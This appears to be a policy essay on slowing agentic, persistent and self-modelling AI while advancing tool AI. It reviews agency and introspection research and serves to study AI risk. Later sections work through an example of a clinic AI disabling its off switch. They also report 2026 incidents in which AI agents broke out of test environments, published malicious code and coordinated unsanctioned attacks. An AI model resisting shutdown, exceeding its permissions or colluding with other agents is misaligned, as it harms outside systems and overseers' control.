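# Slowing humanlike AI while advancing tool AI

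## The proposal and the argument behind it

Some writers on AI policy propose slowing the development of AI systems that pursue goals on their own over long periods, and putting money and talent into systems that serve as tools. In a medical clinic, for example, a doctor can use a model as a tool by typing in a patient's symptoms and test results and having it draft a treatment plan. The doctor then reads, corrects and signs the plan before anything happens to the patient. An autonomous system can instead run the clinic for months. It books patients, orders tests, adjusts prescriptions as results come in, keeps notes on what worked, tracks which kinds of case it gets wrong, and calls a doctor when it estimates that it needs one. Both arrangements could use the same language model.

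The system that runs the clinic has agency, persistence and self-modelling. Agency means choosing a series of actions for their expected effects on the world, without a person deciding each one. Persistence means carrying memory, aims or learned changes from one task or session to the next. Self-modelling means representing and using facts about oneself, such as one's abilities and situation. A generally capable system with all three has humanlike cognition in the proposal's sense. A warm voice or a human face doesn't make a system's cognition humanlike, since a chatbot can have both and still only draft letters. Tool AI informs people or carries out bounded tasks while people choose the goals and the consequential actions.

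Developers already build toward this combination on purpose. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, defines agentic AI by persistent memory, continuous self-reflection and long-horizon objectives, which are nearly the same traits the policy would slow. Most products fall somewhere between the two clinics' systems, though. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on how to interrupt AI systems, describes a scale of autonomy. Tools at the bottom only propose actions for a person to approve. Systems further up handle well-defined subtasks or hand back control when something unexpected happens, and those at the top run continuously, subject only to a human override. Any policy of slowing one end must specify where on that scale the slowing starts.

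### How a text predictor comes to act

Most current systems start from a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous body of text. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the parameters to lower the average of

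−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token that actually came next. The penalty is large wherever the model gave the true continuation a low probability. Nothing in this formula refers to effects on the world. A model fresh from pretraining simply continues text: given a medical question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce four more questions, as an exam paper would.

Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model produces an attempt, a person or a program scores it, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If each attempt is a single answer, the model mostly gets better at answering. But an attempt can also be a long chain of actions, such as opening a file, changing the code, running the tests and trying again, with a score that depends only on whether the program works at the end. Training then reinforces whatever steps lead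 to a working program, which builds something already close to agency into the parameters.

A scaffold is ordinary software that gives a model agency from outside, by calling it repeatedly, providing tools and memory, and acting on its output. Suppose the model writes a line, in an agreed format, requesting a blood count for a particular patient. The scaffold recognises the format, sends the order to the laboratory, waits, pastes the result into the model's next input and calls the model again. The model produces only text, but a nurse draws blood because of it. If the scaffold also saves notes and reloads them every morning, the system has persistence, even though the model's parameters haven't changed. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of travel planning, in which a generative model drafts an itinerary, while an agentic one also makes the bookings and checks them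 against the traveller's other appointments.

Agency can come from a model's training or from the software around it, so a rule that covers only one leaves the other unregulated. For example, a limit on reinforcement learning would not cover a scaffold built around a model trained without reinforcement learning.

### Differential development

The proposal applies an older idea, differential development, which means deliberately changing the order or relative speed at which technologies arrive so that protective or safer ones come before dangerous ones. The idea goes back to *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's survey of disasters that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom started from the view that people will probably develop a feasible technology with large commercial potential even if it is banned, at least in a world with many independent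 powers and limited surveillance, and especially if the technology needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban is sometimes good enough, as with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on nanobots that copy themselves in the wild could be fatal.

Bostrom argues that people can influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. He therefore thinks they should slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. Vaccines and antiviral drugs, for example, should come before biological weapons, and defences against nanotechnology should come before the means to attack with it.

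Bostrom's 2002 paper lists superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to speed up. Bostrom reasoned that humanity must face its dangers at some point anyway, and that an early superintelligence could help with the other threats. Supporters of the present proposal use the same method but distinguish between kinds of AI, slowing humanlike AI and advancing tool AI.

Two decades later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, adapted the idea to ordinary innovation policy. They define it as changing the relative timing of innovations across a portfolio of technologies to reduce a specific risk, and their model case is promoting low-emission energy to curb climate change. Governments and funders may delay or halt technologies that increase the risk, and may advance safety, defensive or substitute technologies. The journal version,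 Sandbrink and colleagues' *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), keeps the substance under a new name. In a separate chapter, also titled *Differential Technology Development*, co-author Anders Sandberg gives examples of the three types. Carbon capture is a safety technology because it modifies the power plant itself. Seat belts are defensive because they reduce the harm a car does without changing its basic technology. Clean energy is a substitute because it gives people the same electricity at less risk.

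In this scheme, tool AI is a substitute for humanlike AI, and solar power shows what its supporters might hope for. According to Sandberg, the price of a solar module has dropped by about 20% with each doubling of the total shipped, so persistent early investment in an uncompetitive product eventually made it competitive with fossil fuels. The comparison is weak because a better language model can be used directly in an agent's scaffold, whereas a cheaper solar panel doesn't improve a coal plant. This is an example of technology coupling, in which progress in one technology predictably leads to another.

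Sandbrink and colleagues say the approach is practical only if people can anticipate what a technology will do and can change when it arrives. They find that both are sometimes possible. Sandberg adds that the approach is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and mix good with bad. AI is among the most general-purpose technologies. The proposal can be read as an attempt to avoid this difficulty by dividing AI into parts whose effects are easier to judge, so it depends on whether that division works. Sandberg applies the method to AI differently, by speeding up safety research relative to capability research, and thinks that shaping a powerful system's motivations is far more feasible than confining it.

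### How this differs from a pause or a rule on uses

A general pause slows every kind of AI. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of how fast to scale up a new technology, gives two reasons to go slowly. A gradual rollout lets society learn whether the technology is harmful before it is widely used, and it gives time to develop laws and technical safeguards. The model can represent the second reason by letting a bad technology turn good at a rate that stays constant or falls as its use spreads, because harms at large scale are harder to mitigate. Both reasons apply to an AI system that drafts treatment plans as well as to one that runs a clinic.

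Writers on this subject use terms loosely. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses "differential technological development" for a policy that might delay all advanced AI, along with advanced nanotechnology and synthetic biology, while funding safety research. The paper also argues that delay eventually does more harm than good, because research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) probably yields less with each added year, while the danger that somebody builds another catastrophic technology continues. Slowing only humanlike AI would reduce this harm, provided that AI tools can do much to guard against the other dangers.

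Differential development influences what laboratories train and what funders pay for, while a rule on uses applies later, when systems are deployed. For example, a health ministry could require a physician's signature on every prescription, whatever software proposed it. That would stop autonomous clinics, but developers could still build autonomous systems for every other industry. Rules on uses also affect development, since a firm that cannot sell an autonomous clinic has less reason to build one.

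The policy also doesn't have to be permanent. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers interviewed experts before writing the Tool AI Pathway, a scenario published by the non-profit Foresight Institute. Nearly all the experts preferred a tool-AI future, at least for the near term. In the discussion below the announcement, the project team explained that people mostly saw this as an interim arrangement that would keep open the option of building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as a person in every area) once society is better prepared. A temporary policy would require less of everyone than a permanent one, but it would also achieve less, because its value depends entirely on how people use the time.

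### The argument in five premises

Stated in full, the case for the policy needs something like the following.

1. Agency, persistence and self-modelling can be separated from general capability well enough for society to slow them on their own.
2. These properties add danger or moral cost beyond what capability brings.
3. Systems without them can deliver most of the benefits that people want from AI.
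4. Advancing those systems does not bring the slowed kind along.
5. Firms and states can be held to the policy against their incentives.

Premises 1 to 4 concern coherence, meaning whether the policy would do good if everybody followed it. Premise 5 concerns enforceability. Each premise can be partly true, and each would weaken the case for the policy in a different way if it were false.

Without premise 1, the policy would become a general pause. The way developers now train models gives some reason to doubt this premise. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest that if high-quality training data runs short, developers may get past the shortage with data that systems generate by interacting with simulations and the real world. If general capability comes to depend on such training, a lab could not easily build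 a capable system without also giving it practice in acting.

Premise 2 is comparative, so it requires agents to pose a danger or moral problem that AI without agency does not. The added danger might be that a system with long-running aims acts against its operators to achieve them. The added moral problem might be that such a system has moral status, meaning interests that count for their own sake. A model that explains to any caller how to make a pathogen does not support the premise, because it is dangerous without any agency and slowing agents would not make it safer.

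If premise 3 is only partly true, the policy is still coherent but means giving up more benefits. The Foresight Institute's scenario explores the possibility that advanced tools could supply many of the benefits people associate with AGI. Sandberg is less hopeful about limiting what AI systems may do, because he thinks such limits rule out many of the most valuable applications, including self-driving vehicles. The disagreement is partly about how much the speed and convenience of leaving people out are worth. For example, requiring a doctor to approve every step in a clinic adds a safeguard but also delays care.

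Premises 1 and 4 are in tension. If agency is a thin layer that a developer can leave off without loss, somebody else can add it back with a scaffold, and every improvement to the tool also improves the agent that people could make from it. If agency and general capability are inseparable, nobody can easily turn a tool into an agent, but slowing agents also means slowing capability. The argument needs a middle case, in which developers can leave out properties such as agency without losing too much, and other people cannot easily add them back.

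Sandberg's review of past attempts to restrain technologies offers some guidance on premise 5. It finds that bans can work where the infrastructure is large, expensive and visible, where few people want the technology, or where one authority decides. They tend to fail where the technology is cheap and easy to hide, the incentives are strong and many parties are involved. States have largely kept to the ban on blinding laser weapons. The United States tried to restrict the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s and largely failed because code is easy to copy. Training a frontier model requires large, visible infrastructure, as in the cases where bans can work, but a scaffold is code and, like encryption software, is easy to copy.

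The two halves of the policy also differ in difficulty. Sandberg points out that one willing funder may be enough to advance a safer technology, and funding research is politically easier than banning a technology. Delaying a technology requires restraint from everyone able to build it. If the policy is only partly carried out, the most likely result is therefore that tools are subsidized while work on agents continues as before. Whether that makes the world safer or less safe depends on premise 4.

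By late 2026 agents are in wide commercial use. OpenAI's agent Codex and its ChatGPT for Work have more than 40 million combined weekly users, according to an October report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026). In a McKinsey survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents at large organisations said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Bostrom's examples mostly concerned technologies that did not yet exist, whereas this policy would now have to halt or reverse a trend. It may still be possible to delay the more autonomous systems, but use is moving towards them too. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, report that the share of individual Codex users who hand over at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first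 half of 2026.

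## Agency, persistence and self-modelling as separate properties

A coding agent that works alone for eight hours has agency. Whether it also has persistence depends on what remains when the job ends, and whether it has self-modelling depends on what it represents about itself while it works. Premise 1 requires these properties to be separable from general capability, so each needs a testable definition.

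### Agency

The loosest definition of agency is based on behaviour. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe given its position and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and holds that anything whose behaviour it predicts reliably and in volume really does have beliefs. An observer could measure agency this way by making many such predictions and counting how many came true. A chess computer does well, because it will predictably leave a knight alone if taking it would mean losing a rook. But Dennett also mentions an electrician who protected a water pump by supposing that lightning wants the best path to ground. The method works on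 thermostats too, so a rule that slowed everything predictable in this way would cover them as well.

A causal definition is stricter. According to Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, a system is an agent if it would act differently had its actions affected the world differently. They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

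0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and going left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter now puts the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse learns of this, the two figures swap and the mouse starts going left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water very well, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Under this definition a thermostat is not an agent, because it would go on switching the heater as before if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, since the designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the training process adapts to a changed world but the finished policy generally does not. Language models complicate this because they can respond when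 a person tells them about a change, even though their parameters also stay fixed in use. A tester could tell a coding agent that the command for running tests now deletes the project, and see whether it stops using the command. However, a chat model would also change its advice, so the test detects sensitivity to consequences but does not show how much the system does by itself.

A policy of slowing agency also needs degrees. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has to reach a given goal:

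GD = (A − B) / (C − B).

Here A is the model's average score on a task, B is the average score of random actions, and C is the score the model would get if it made full use of its relevant abilities. In one task, the model tries to build the tallest two-block tower it can. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement is imprecise. To estimate C, the researchers test how accurately the model measures one block when that is its only task, then simulate a builder with that accuracy. If random towers average 15 cm, full use of ability would give 17 cm and the model averages 16 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5.

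Most of the eight models in the study, all from early 2025 or before, scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Newer models may well do better. For premise 1, the relevant finding is that goal-directedness and task performance diverged. A weak model that uses its full ability can score 1, which is higher than a stronger model that uses only part of its ability.

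Behaviour can still mislead, so Arghal, Chen and colleagues also examined a model's internal representations as it moved across a grid towards a goal (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 2026). They found that the model encoded a rough map of its own position and the goal's, and that its moves were broadly consistent with this map. This is better evidence that the model acts for an expected effect than a high score alone.

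In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) grade AI agents on five levels by how much control people have handed over. At the first level, a program just displays the model's output. At the second, the output determines which of two branches the program follows. At the third, the model chooses a function to run and its inputs, and at the fourth it also decides whether to continue and what to do next. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk to people rises with each level and that developers should not build agents at the fifth.

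These levels are very practical because an auditor can determine them from a program's source code, but they don't measure duration or stakes. An agent that writes and runs a ten-line script in a sealed test environment is at the top level, while one that has managed a company's purchasing for a year by choosing among fixed functions is a level lower. A usable measure of agency would combine the permissions that Mitchell and colleagues list with a test of how the system uses them.

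### Objections to measuring agency

By 2025, people were calling so many different systems agents that Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, judged the word useless without a new definition. Developers still define it differently. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that OpenAI defines agents as systems that accomplish tasks independently for a user, whereas Anthropic requires the language model to direct its own process and use of tools. Two laboratories could therefore both test "agents" but study different kinds of system.

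Bent's remedy is to require that an agentic system measurably change its environment, pursue goals through several steps, and keep a representation of its surroundings that persists between interactions. Systems that qualify then get a grade on five dimensions, including continuity over time. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* similarly reserves "agentic AI" for systems, usually of several coordinated agents, that pursue complex objectives over extended periods. Both definitions make some persistence part of agency. They may describe current products well, but they rule out agency without persistence by definition, and premise 1 depends on whether such agency is possible.

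A deeper objection is that agency depends on the observer. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues start from four common conditions for agency: a system must have a boundary with its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have goals, and adapt its actions to them. They argue that an observer must make an arbitrary choice to judge any of these. Even a broken thermostat stuck at 20° can count as pursuing the goal of 20°. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge a similar dependence in their own method, where the modeller's choice of variables affects what counts as a decision. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) gives a case where their algorithm finds an agent in one diagram of a situation but not in another diagram of essentially the same situation.

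This weakens the policy less than it might seem to. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, and speed limits work because everyone measures against the road. A rule on agency would likewise have to specify where the system ends and which actions count. In the autonomous clinic, the language model alone is a text generator, but the model together with its scaffold and the ordering software is a system that runs a clinic. A firm hoping to escape the rule would argue for the narrower definition, so any legal test, such as the one Anthony Aguirre has proposed for strong autonomy, has to define the system's boundary in advance.

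In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle reject measuring agency altogether. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and sometimes to machines, in particular social settings, so it makes no sense to describe models as having more and more of it. They criticise Mitchell and colleagues for treating full autonomy as attainable, and they suspect that talk of agents suits companies that would like to shift blame to their software. The point about blame is a good reason to place legal duties on developers and operators, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to measure. Whether a program can order a blood test without a doctor's approval depends on its permissions, whatever people call the program.

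### Persistence

Persistence covers stored memory, continuing aims and continued learning, and a system can have one without the others.

Stored memory is the simplest to test. A tester tells the system something in one session, asks about it in the next, then erases the store and asks again. A system needs very few other abilities to have this kind of memory. Bent rates an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner at the middle level for continuity over time because it keeps a map, a cleaning history and its charger's location, yet it cannot improve with experience.

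A system has continuing aims if it keeps pursuing the same objective as circumstances change. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measures the opposite tendency, goal drift, by giving an agent a goal, exposing it to competing goals and tracking how far its behaviour departs from a baseline over more than 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. All the agents drifted more when they had to adapt over long periods under pressure, though some drifted much less than others.

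In a later study, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. Recent models mostly kept to the goal under pressure. But when they were given the record of earlier work by a weaker agent that had drifted from the goal, they often adopted the drift and failed to correct it. A system can evidently pick up an aim from the text it reads, so replacing the model need not remove a bad aim if the old record stays. However, both studies cover one long stretch of work, and neither directly tests whether an aim survives from one session to another.

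Continued learning means that use changes the model's parameters. Anyone with access to the parameters can check this by comparing copies from before and after use. Bent gives the example of a document classifier that periodically retrains on checked data. It learns, but nobody would say it is pursuing anything.

Memory and learning are harder to tell apart when a scaffold saves notes on which methods worked, because the agent then improves with practice although its parameters never change. The distinction is still useful to an operator, who can read the notes and delete a bad one. Finding and removing a single lesson stored in billions of parameters is much harder.

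### Self-modelling

Self-modelling also has distinct parts. One is a system's knowledge of its situation, such as what kind of system it is, which tools it has and whether the current conversation is a test. Testers can check this knowledge by asking questions to which they know the answers, but a system can answer correctly without introspecting. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) points out that a model may correctly call itself a transformer-based language model because training taught it to.

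A model knows its own dispositions if it can predict how it would behave. To test this, researchers ask a model what it would do in some case, then present the case, and compare its predictions with those of another model trained on the same record of its behaviour. If the first model predicts better, it is using information that the record lacks. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Binder and colleagues in which models did have this advantage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a contrary result by Song and colleagues. When models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgements matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

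Introspection is the most demanding part. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, requires a model's description of its internal state to be accurate and to change if the state changes. The model must not have worked out the description by reading its own earlier output. It must also register the state as its own before reporting it, so a model that says "I am thinking about love" under a blind impulse to produce the word "love" doesn't qualify. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, accept a minimal case of introspection in which a model correctly inferred its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. This case fails Lindsey's test if the model inferred its temperature from the text it had just written.

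Lindsey's main experiment changes a model's internal state and tests whether the model can detect the change. As a model reads, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey subtracted the activations for ordinary text from those for text in capital letters, which left a vector representing "all caps". Lindsey then added that vector while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model sometimes said it did, and connected the thought with loudness or shouting, before the injection had affected any words it could have read back. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best, doing this about 20% of the time at the most favourable layer and strength. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed, that some of the colourful detail in their reports may be invented, and that the experiments do not directly establish the final requirement.

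Zou and colleagues removed the need to interpret free-form answers. Their prompt contains ten labelled positions, and in some trials they alter the model's internal state h at one of them:

h′ = h + α‖h‖v,

where v is a vector of length 1 for some concept and α sets the strength. The text stays the same, and the model must name the position or answer "none". Three small open models named the correct position in 44%, 54% and 66% of altered trials on average, against 10% for guessing. Vectors of the same size in random directions did not produce the effect, and neither did writing the concept's name into the text.

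The averages are somewhat inflated because the team kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in calibration. Reliability also varied greatly with small changes of format. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, the Llama model correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the unaltered trials.

Critics question whether this is introspection. Singh and colleagues argue that a general anomaly detector would produce the same behaviour. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change counts as introspection if the report depends on that change and is not a direct translation of it into words. This dispute matters less for the policy than what Zou and colleagues found inside the models. A group of 32 components, about 3% to 4% of their kind, influenced whether a model reported a change, while one or two others in a later layer helped select the position. Resetting the larger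 group could suppress the report even when information about the position was still present.

A model can therefore hold information about its own state and fail to report it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) shows that a poorly chosen prompt could lead an inspector to conclude wrongly that a model lacks this ability. When researchers asked a model whether they had injected a concept, without further explanation, an injection raised its probability of answering "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. After they added an explanation of how a model might have access to its earlier states, detection rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

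### Scoring hard cases

The table scores typical versions of seven systems. AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. The emulated brain is a hypothetical computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person does.

| System | Agency | Persistence | Self-modelling | Generally capable | Humanlike manner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
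| AlphaFold | None | None | None | No | None |
| Trading bot | Low with fixed rules, higher if it replans | Records, holdings, a fixed aim | Its own holdings and limits | No | None |
| Stateless chat model | Low | None | Some | Yes | Strong |
| Companion character with memory | Low | Stored memory | Some, mixed with fiction | Yes | Strong |
| Coding agent limited to one session | High | None after the session | Some | Yes | Slight |
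| Long-running general agent | High | Memory and aims, sometimes learning | Some to high | Yes | Optional |
| Emulated human brain | High | Memory, aims and learning | High | Yes | Strong |

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) notes that people don't usually count AlphaFold as an agent because it only makes predictions. The trading bot is harder to classify. If it follows fixed rules, it fails Kenton and colleagues' test for the same reason as the thermostat, even though it trades real money without supervision. If it works out a new strategy when its trades start to affect prices differently, it passes, but only within one market.

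The coding agent has agency without persistence, since its operator wipes its workspace after every job. The companion remembers a user's birthday for years but does little except reply, so it has persistence without much agency. A stateless chat model can have some self-modelling with little agency or persistence. Even the emulated brain could lose its persistence if its owner restarted it from the same saved copy for every task. It would still plan and know itself, but it would remember nothing from earlier tasks.

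A humanlike manner is separate from agency, persistence and self-modelling. Mitchell and colleagues list personification, the degree to which a designer makes an agent resemble a person, separately from their levels of autonomy. ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, had none of the three properties. It used fixed rules to turn people's statements back into questions, yet some of them confided in it. The companion in the table is harder to classify, because its remarks about its moods sound like introspection but may only be lines for a character. A regulator who judged systems by how humanlike they seem would restrict the companion and overlook the coding agent.

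### Whether safety needs self-modelling

Some self-modelling seems worth encouraging. The clinic's autonomous system calls a doctor when it estimates that it needs one, which it could not do without a model of its own limits. Operators also want models to explain their actions. Lindsey expects that well-grounded self-reports could make models more transparent, but suggests that the same ability might also help them deceive.

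The objection is weaker for calibrated doubt than for honest self-report. A forecasting system that gives a 70% chance of rain expresses uncertainty about the weather without needing a model of itself. AlphaFold likewise attaches confidence scores to the parts of its predicted structures. If a system needs information about its own error rate, ordinary software can often record it. A clinic could log the kinds of cases its model got wrong and automatically send similar ones to a doctor. The combined system would then represent its own limits, but in a short table that people can read and correct.

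Honest self-report has no such substitute, because the relevant facts are inside the model. Current models do this poorly. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, when researchers planted hints about the answers in questions, models used the hints, but their written reasoning usually didn't mention them. Better introspection might help, although a model can still omit reasons it has correctly identified.

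A developer who wanted the benefit with less of the danger would therefore try to include some kinds of self-knowledge and leave out others. Almost any working system needs knowledge of its tools, while knowledge of whether a conversation is a test is useful mainly to a system that behaves differently under observation. The experiments don't show that anyone can train in the first kind and keep out the second, and a policy that slowed self-modelling as a whole would probably reduce safety somewhat.

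### One target or three

A policy against humanlike cognition would therefore have to measure and slow agency, persistence and self-modelling separately. Persistence is the easiest to limit without reducing general capability, since an operator can erase memory, end sessions and leave the parameters unchanged without making the model worse at any individual task. Limiting agency through permissions is nearly as simple.

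Limiting agency in training is a separate problem, because Chai and Railton regard acting as a basic way of learning. Their example is AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself and improved as its developers removed human input. Kenton and colleagues distinguish a training process from its finished product, which suggests a partial solution. A developer might let a system learn by acting and then deploy it only to answer questions. It is also disputed whether the system would keep goals from that training, and whether long tasks require goals at all.

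Self-modelling is the hardest of the three properties to separate. In Lindsey's study, the most capable models generally showed the most introspective awareness, though the trend was uneven and depended on how developers had finished training them. Zou and colleagues found a form of this awareness in models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so a cap on model size would not prevent it.

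There is still a case for preventing the combination of agency, persistence and self-modelling. An agent that forgets everything each evening will struggle to carry out a plan lasting months, and a system that remembers but never acts only stores information. If the danger lies in having all three properties together, a policy could restrict persistence, which is the easiest to control, and leave useful self-modelling alone. However, persistence is also the easiest to restore, because a user can save an agent's notes in a file and paste them in the next morning.

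## Reasons for slowing these properties in particular

Ending an agent's sessions or wiping its notes makes it less useful to its users, so supporters of the policy have to show how society would benefit. Premise 2 is that agency, persistence and self-modelling add dangers or moral problems beyond those that come with capability. Its defenders worry that people could lose control of such systems, that the systems could suffer, and that people could wrongly treat them as persons. These worries come from different literatures, and they don't all apply to the same property.

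### Why a system might resist its operators

The worry about control rests on instrumental goals, which are subgoals that help with almost any final goal, such as staying in operation or gaining resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Roughly, the argument is that a system that chooses actions for their expected effect on some goal will usually get further if it keeps running, has more money and computing power, and keeps the same goal. It therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off, retraining it or taking its resources away, unless its goal gives some weight to letting them. It has this reason even if nobody gave it a wish to survive, and a capable enough system will succeed in stopping them.

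Some invented numbers make the role of each property clearer. Suppose the autonomous clinic treats 1,000 patients a month and its only goal is to treat as many as possible. At the start of each month there is a 10% chance that the managers switch it off for good. It could disable the switch beforehand, but that would take time in which it could have treated 200 patients. If its goal covers a single month, it expects to treat 900 patients by leaving the switch alone and 800 by disabling it, so it leaves the switch alone. If its goal covers a year, it expects to treat

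1,000 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹²) ≈ 6,500

patients with the switch working and 11,800 with the switch disabled. The system is equally capable in both cases and only the length of its aim differs, so persistence matters here as well as agency. The calculation also needs a little self-modelling, because the system has to represent the fact that managers can switch it off and what would happen to its count if they did.

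The clinic example has an obvious weakness: its system maximises only a single number. Current models are messier than that, and Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models they tested did not make full use of their abilities to reach a goal. A developer could also change the goal, for instance by giving no credit for patients treated after the system has tampered with the switch. Much of the dispute is about whether anyone can reliably train such a preference into a system that learns its goals instead of having them written down. The argument identifies a pressure that should grow as systems plan better over longer periods, but it doesn't establish how strong that pressure is in any actual model.

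It also assumes that the system already has a goal. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio offers hypotheses about where these goals come from. One is that pretraining already contributes some, because people wrote the training text while pursuing goals, and a model that imitates the text reproduces their goal-seeking patterns. Survival and control over one's circumstances are among the most common themes in that text.

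Three forms of reinforcement learning then add to these properties. Reasoning training rewards a private chain of thought that leads to a correct answer on problems with checkable answers. Agentic training rewards completing tasks with software tools or by dealing with people. Alignment training rewards behaviour that human raters approve of, or that another model predicts they would approve of. The rewards adjust the network only during training, but afterwards the model keeps behaving as if it were still receiving them.

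Bengio is especially concerned that nobody fully specifies these goals. Pleasing raters is a vague aim, and a model can achieve it by flattering them or withholding information. Sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells people what they want to hear, is a common example. By the instrumental argument, a model that learns it will be replaced may then act to prevent this, and several agents with overlapping goals benefit from communicating. Bengio uses words like "seek" as shorthand for observable behaviour, and the account does not require the systems to have experiences.

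If this is right, limiting agentic training alone would address only part of the cause, since imitation and alignment training also give systems goals. That helps explain why Bengio proposes a different kind of training, which would produce predictors without goals. But agency still matters, because it lets a system go beyond flattering its user and take actions that can harm people outside the conversation.

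### The incidents of 2026

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, provides evidence of effects outside the laboratory. It covers four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All four happened during exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

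OpenAI had a larger incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes a multi-day hack that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack.

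There are at least three ways to read these events: as faulty tests, as the reckless pursuit of a task, or as self-preservation.

The tests were faulty. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly described the internet as a simulation, but it later decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote. Unintended internet access also can't explain a separate incident mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there.

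The September assessment gives good evidence that Mythos 5 acted recklessly. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly acknowledged evidence that the systems were real only about 1% of the time. The researchers then reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, with added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went out of bounds in about 45% of runs with or without the added signs. When the output explicitly said that the host was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

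In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model first concluded that it was on a replica of the whole internet, then realised its error and stopped. Its stopping may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

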